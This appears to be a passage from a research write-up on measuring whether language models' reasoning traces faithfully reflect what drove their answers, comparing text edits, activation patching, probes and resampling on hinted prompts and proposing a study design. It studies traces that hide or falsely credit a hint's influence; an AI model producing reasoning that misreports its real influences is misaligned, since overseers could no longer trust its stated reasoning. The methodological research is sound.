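No published study seems to have scored the same traces with all four measures. One of the closest, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026), applied a text edit and an activation patch to the same reasoning steps. Its prompts list facts about made-up words, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the word it reaches at each step. The prompts contain no hints, so the study concerns only dependence.

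Each step had a second version of the prompt, in which one changed fact led to a different word and so to a different, known answer. The text test replaced the word in the trace with the one from the changed version and let the model continue. The patching test kept the original text but replaced the activations at that word with those from the changed version. A step passed only if the model gave the predicted answer.

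In Qwen3-4B, 88.2% of the steps passed the text test and 76.9% passed the patching test. On matched steps, 111 passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test. These figures imply about 851 matched steps, of which 640 passed both tests and 86 failed both. Raw agreement is then 85% and kappa is about 0.50. Of the 211 steps that failed at least one test, 41% failed both.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion that text editing overstates faithfulness seems too strong. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the model needs for its answer, they got the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Patching therefore misses some real dependence, which could explain part of the gap between the two methods. Text editing also measures something somewhat different. If the answer changes because the model reads the edited word, the answer does depend on the text of the trace,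 even if patching one layer can't reproduce the effect.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* compares two scores for the same items. The simpler one is the overlap between the features active in the direct answer and those active after reasoning, and the other is the effect of removing the shared features. If both scores are split at their medians, items with high overlap are only 8% more likely than items overall to show a large effect, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.08. Overlap is therefore a weak indicator of how much the answer depends on the shared features.

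### A study with all four measures

A full comparison needs an open-weight reasoning model that shows its raw traces. Suppose researchers take 400 questions and use 200 only to train the probe and choose the patching sites. They run each of the other 200 questions 100 times under each of five conditions: no cue, a placebo, the professor hint, the metadata tags and a computation hint. The questions should include some with stable answers without a hint, so that accidental flips are rare, and some with uncertain answers, so that gradual influence can be detected.

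For each question, they draw two professor-hint traces at random, whatever answers those traces reach, so that the sample includes negative cases. They do the same for the other cues. Each measure then has to give one score per trace:

| Measure | Score for one trace | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Estimated minimum share of hinted answers due to the hint, or zero if the trace reaches another answer; separately, the share of judges who say the trace credits the hint | Fresh runs and different judges |
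| Resampling | Rate of the hinted answer after pasting the trace up to the sentence before it states its answer, minus the rate with no trace | New continuations |
| Probe | Score at one fixed token | A probe trained on different questions |
| Patching | Change in the answer margin from patching a fixed set of sites together, minus the change from a control patch | Activations from another unhinted run |

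Averaging sentence or site scores would hide a single decisive one, as it does in the step-removal score, and taking the maximum would tend to give long traces higher scores. The pasted trace avoids both problems because it tests all the sentences together. For patching, researchers can choose sites by their role, such as the last token of the hint and the last token before the answer, so that every trace has the same number of sites. Cutting each trace only once also limits the computation. The 400 professor-hint traces would need 80,000 continuations, with 100 per trace when the hint is in the prompt and 100 when it is not.

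Researchers can use the placebo traces to set the thresholds. If each measure flags traces that score higher than 95% of the placebo traces, the yes-or-no labels become comparable. The researchers can then report kappa, the share of flagged traces that the measures have in common, each measure's reliability, and the full matrix of correlations across cues. They should calculate the uncertainty by question, because traces from the same question aren't independent.

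Bürger and colleagues point out that comparing prompts with and without a cue can't show whether the cue influenced a particular response. More runs don't remove this limit on the flip score. All traces that reach the hinted answer to the same question therefore get the same flip score, but resampling, probes and patching can give them different scores. The study can test whether these three measures pick out the same traces within a question, but it can compare them with the flip test only across questions.

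### What to do when the measures disagree

A disagreement usually has several possible explanations, and the next test should separate them:

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, but no probe signal | The flip was an accident; the hint acted after the token the probe reads; the probe doesn't recognize this type of hint | Run the question 100 times without the hint; if the hinted answer is rare, try the probe at later tokens |
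| Probe signal, but no flip | The model represents the hint without using it; the hint had an effect too small to change this answer; the probe detects a hard question | Compare answer rates over 100 runs with and without the hint, then run the probe on the placebo version |
| Flip, but the pasted trace has no effect | The hint bypasses the text; the model distrusts the pasted text | Keep the hint, remove the trace and ask for an immediate answer |
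| The pasted trace has an effect, but there is no flip | The unhinted run reached the hinted answer by chance; the model could have written the same argument without the hint | Compare how often runs with and without the hint reach that answer |
| Flip, but patching has no effect | The influence is spread over many sites; it is already in the words of the trace; the patch is in the wrong place | Try the patch on computation hints; if it works there, patch the hint's tokens while the model writes a new trace |
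| Patching has an effect, but there is no flip | The site matters for any answer; the hint reduced the model's preference without reversing it | Patch in activations from a run in which the professor backs another option |
| The trace credits the hint, but nothing else registers | The hint only confirmed the answer; the trace gives false credit; the other measures are too insensitive | Compare answer rates over 100 runs with and without the hint, and check the other measures on computation hints |

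A hint may have had an effect even if no measure registers one. Bürger and colleagues report only how often traces miss an influence, not how often they correctly report its absence, because experiments of this kind rarely provide reliable negative cases. For example, a hint could lead ten runs in a hundred to the hinted answer and turn ten others away from it. The rate of the hinted answer would then be the same with and without the hint, although the hint changed 20 answers.
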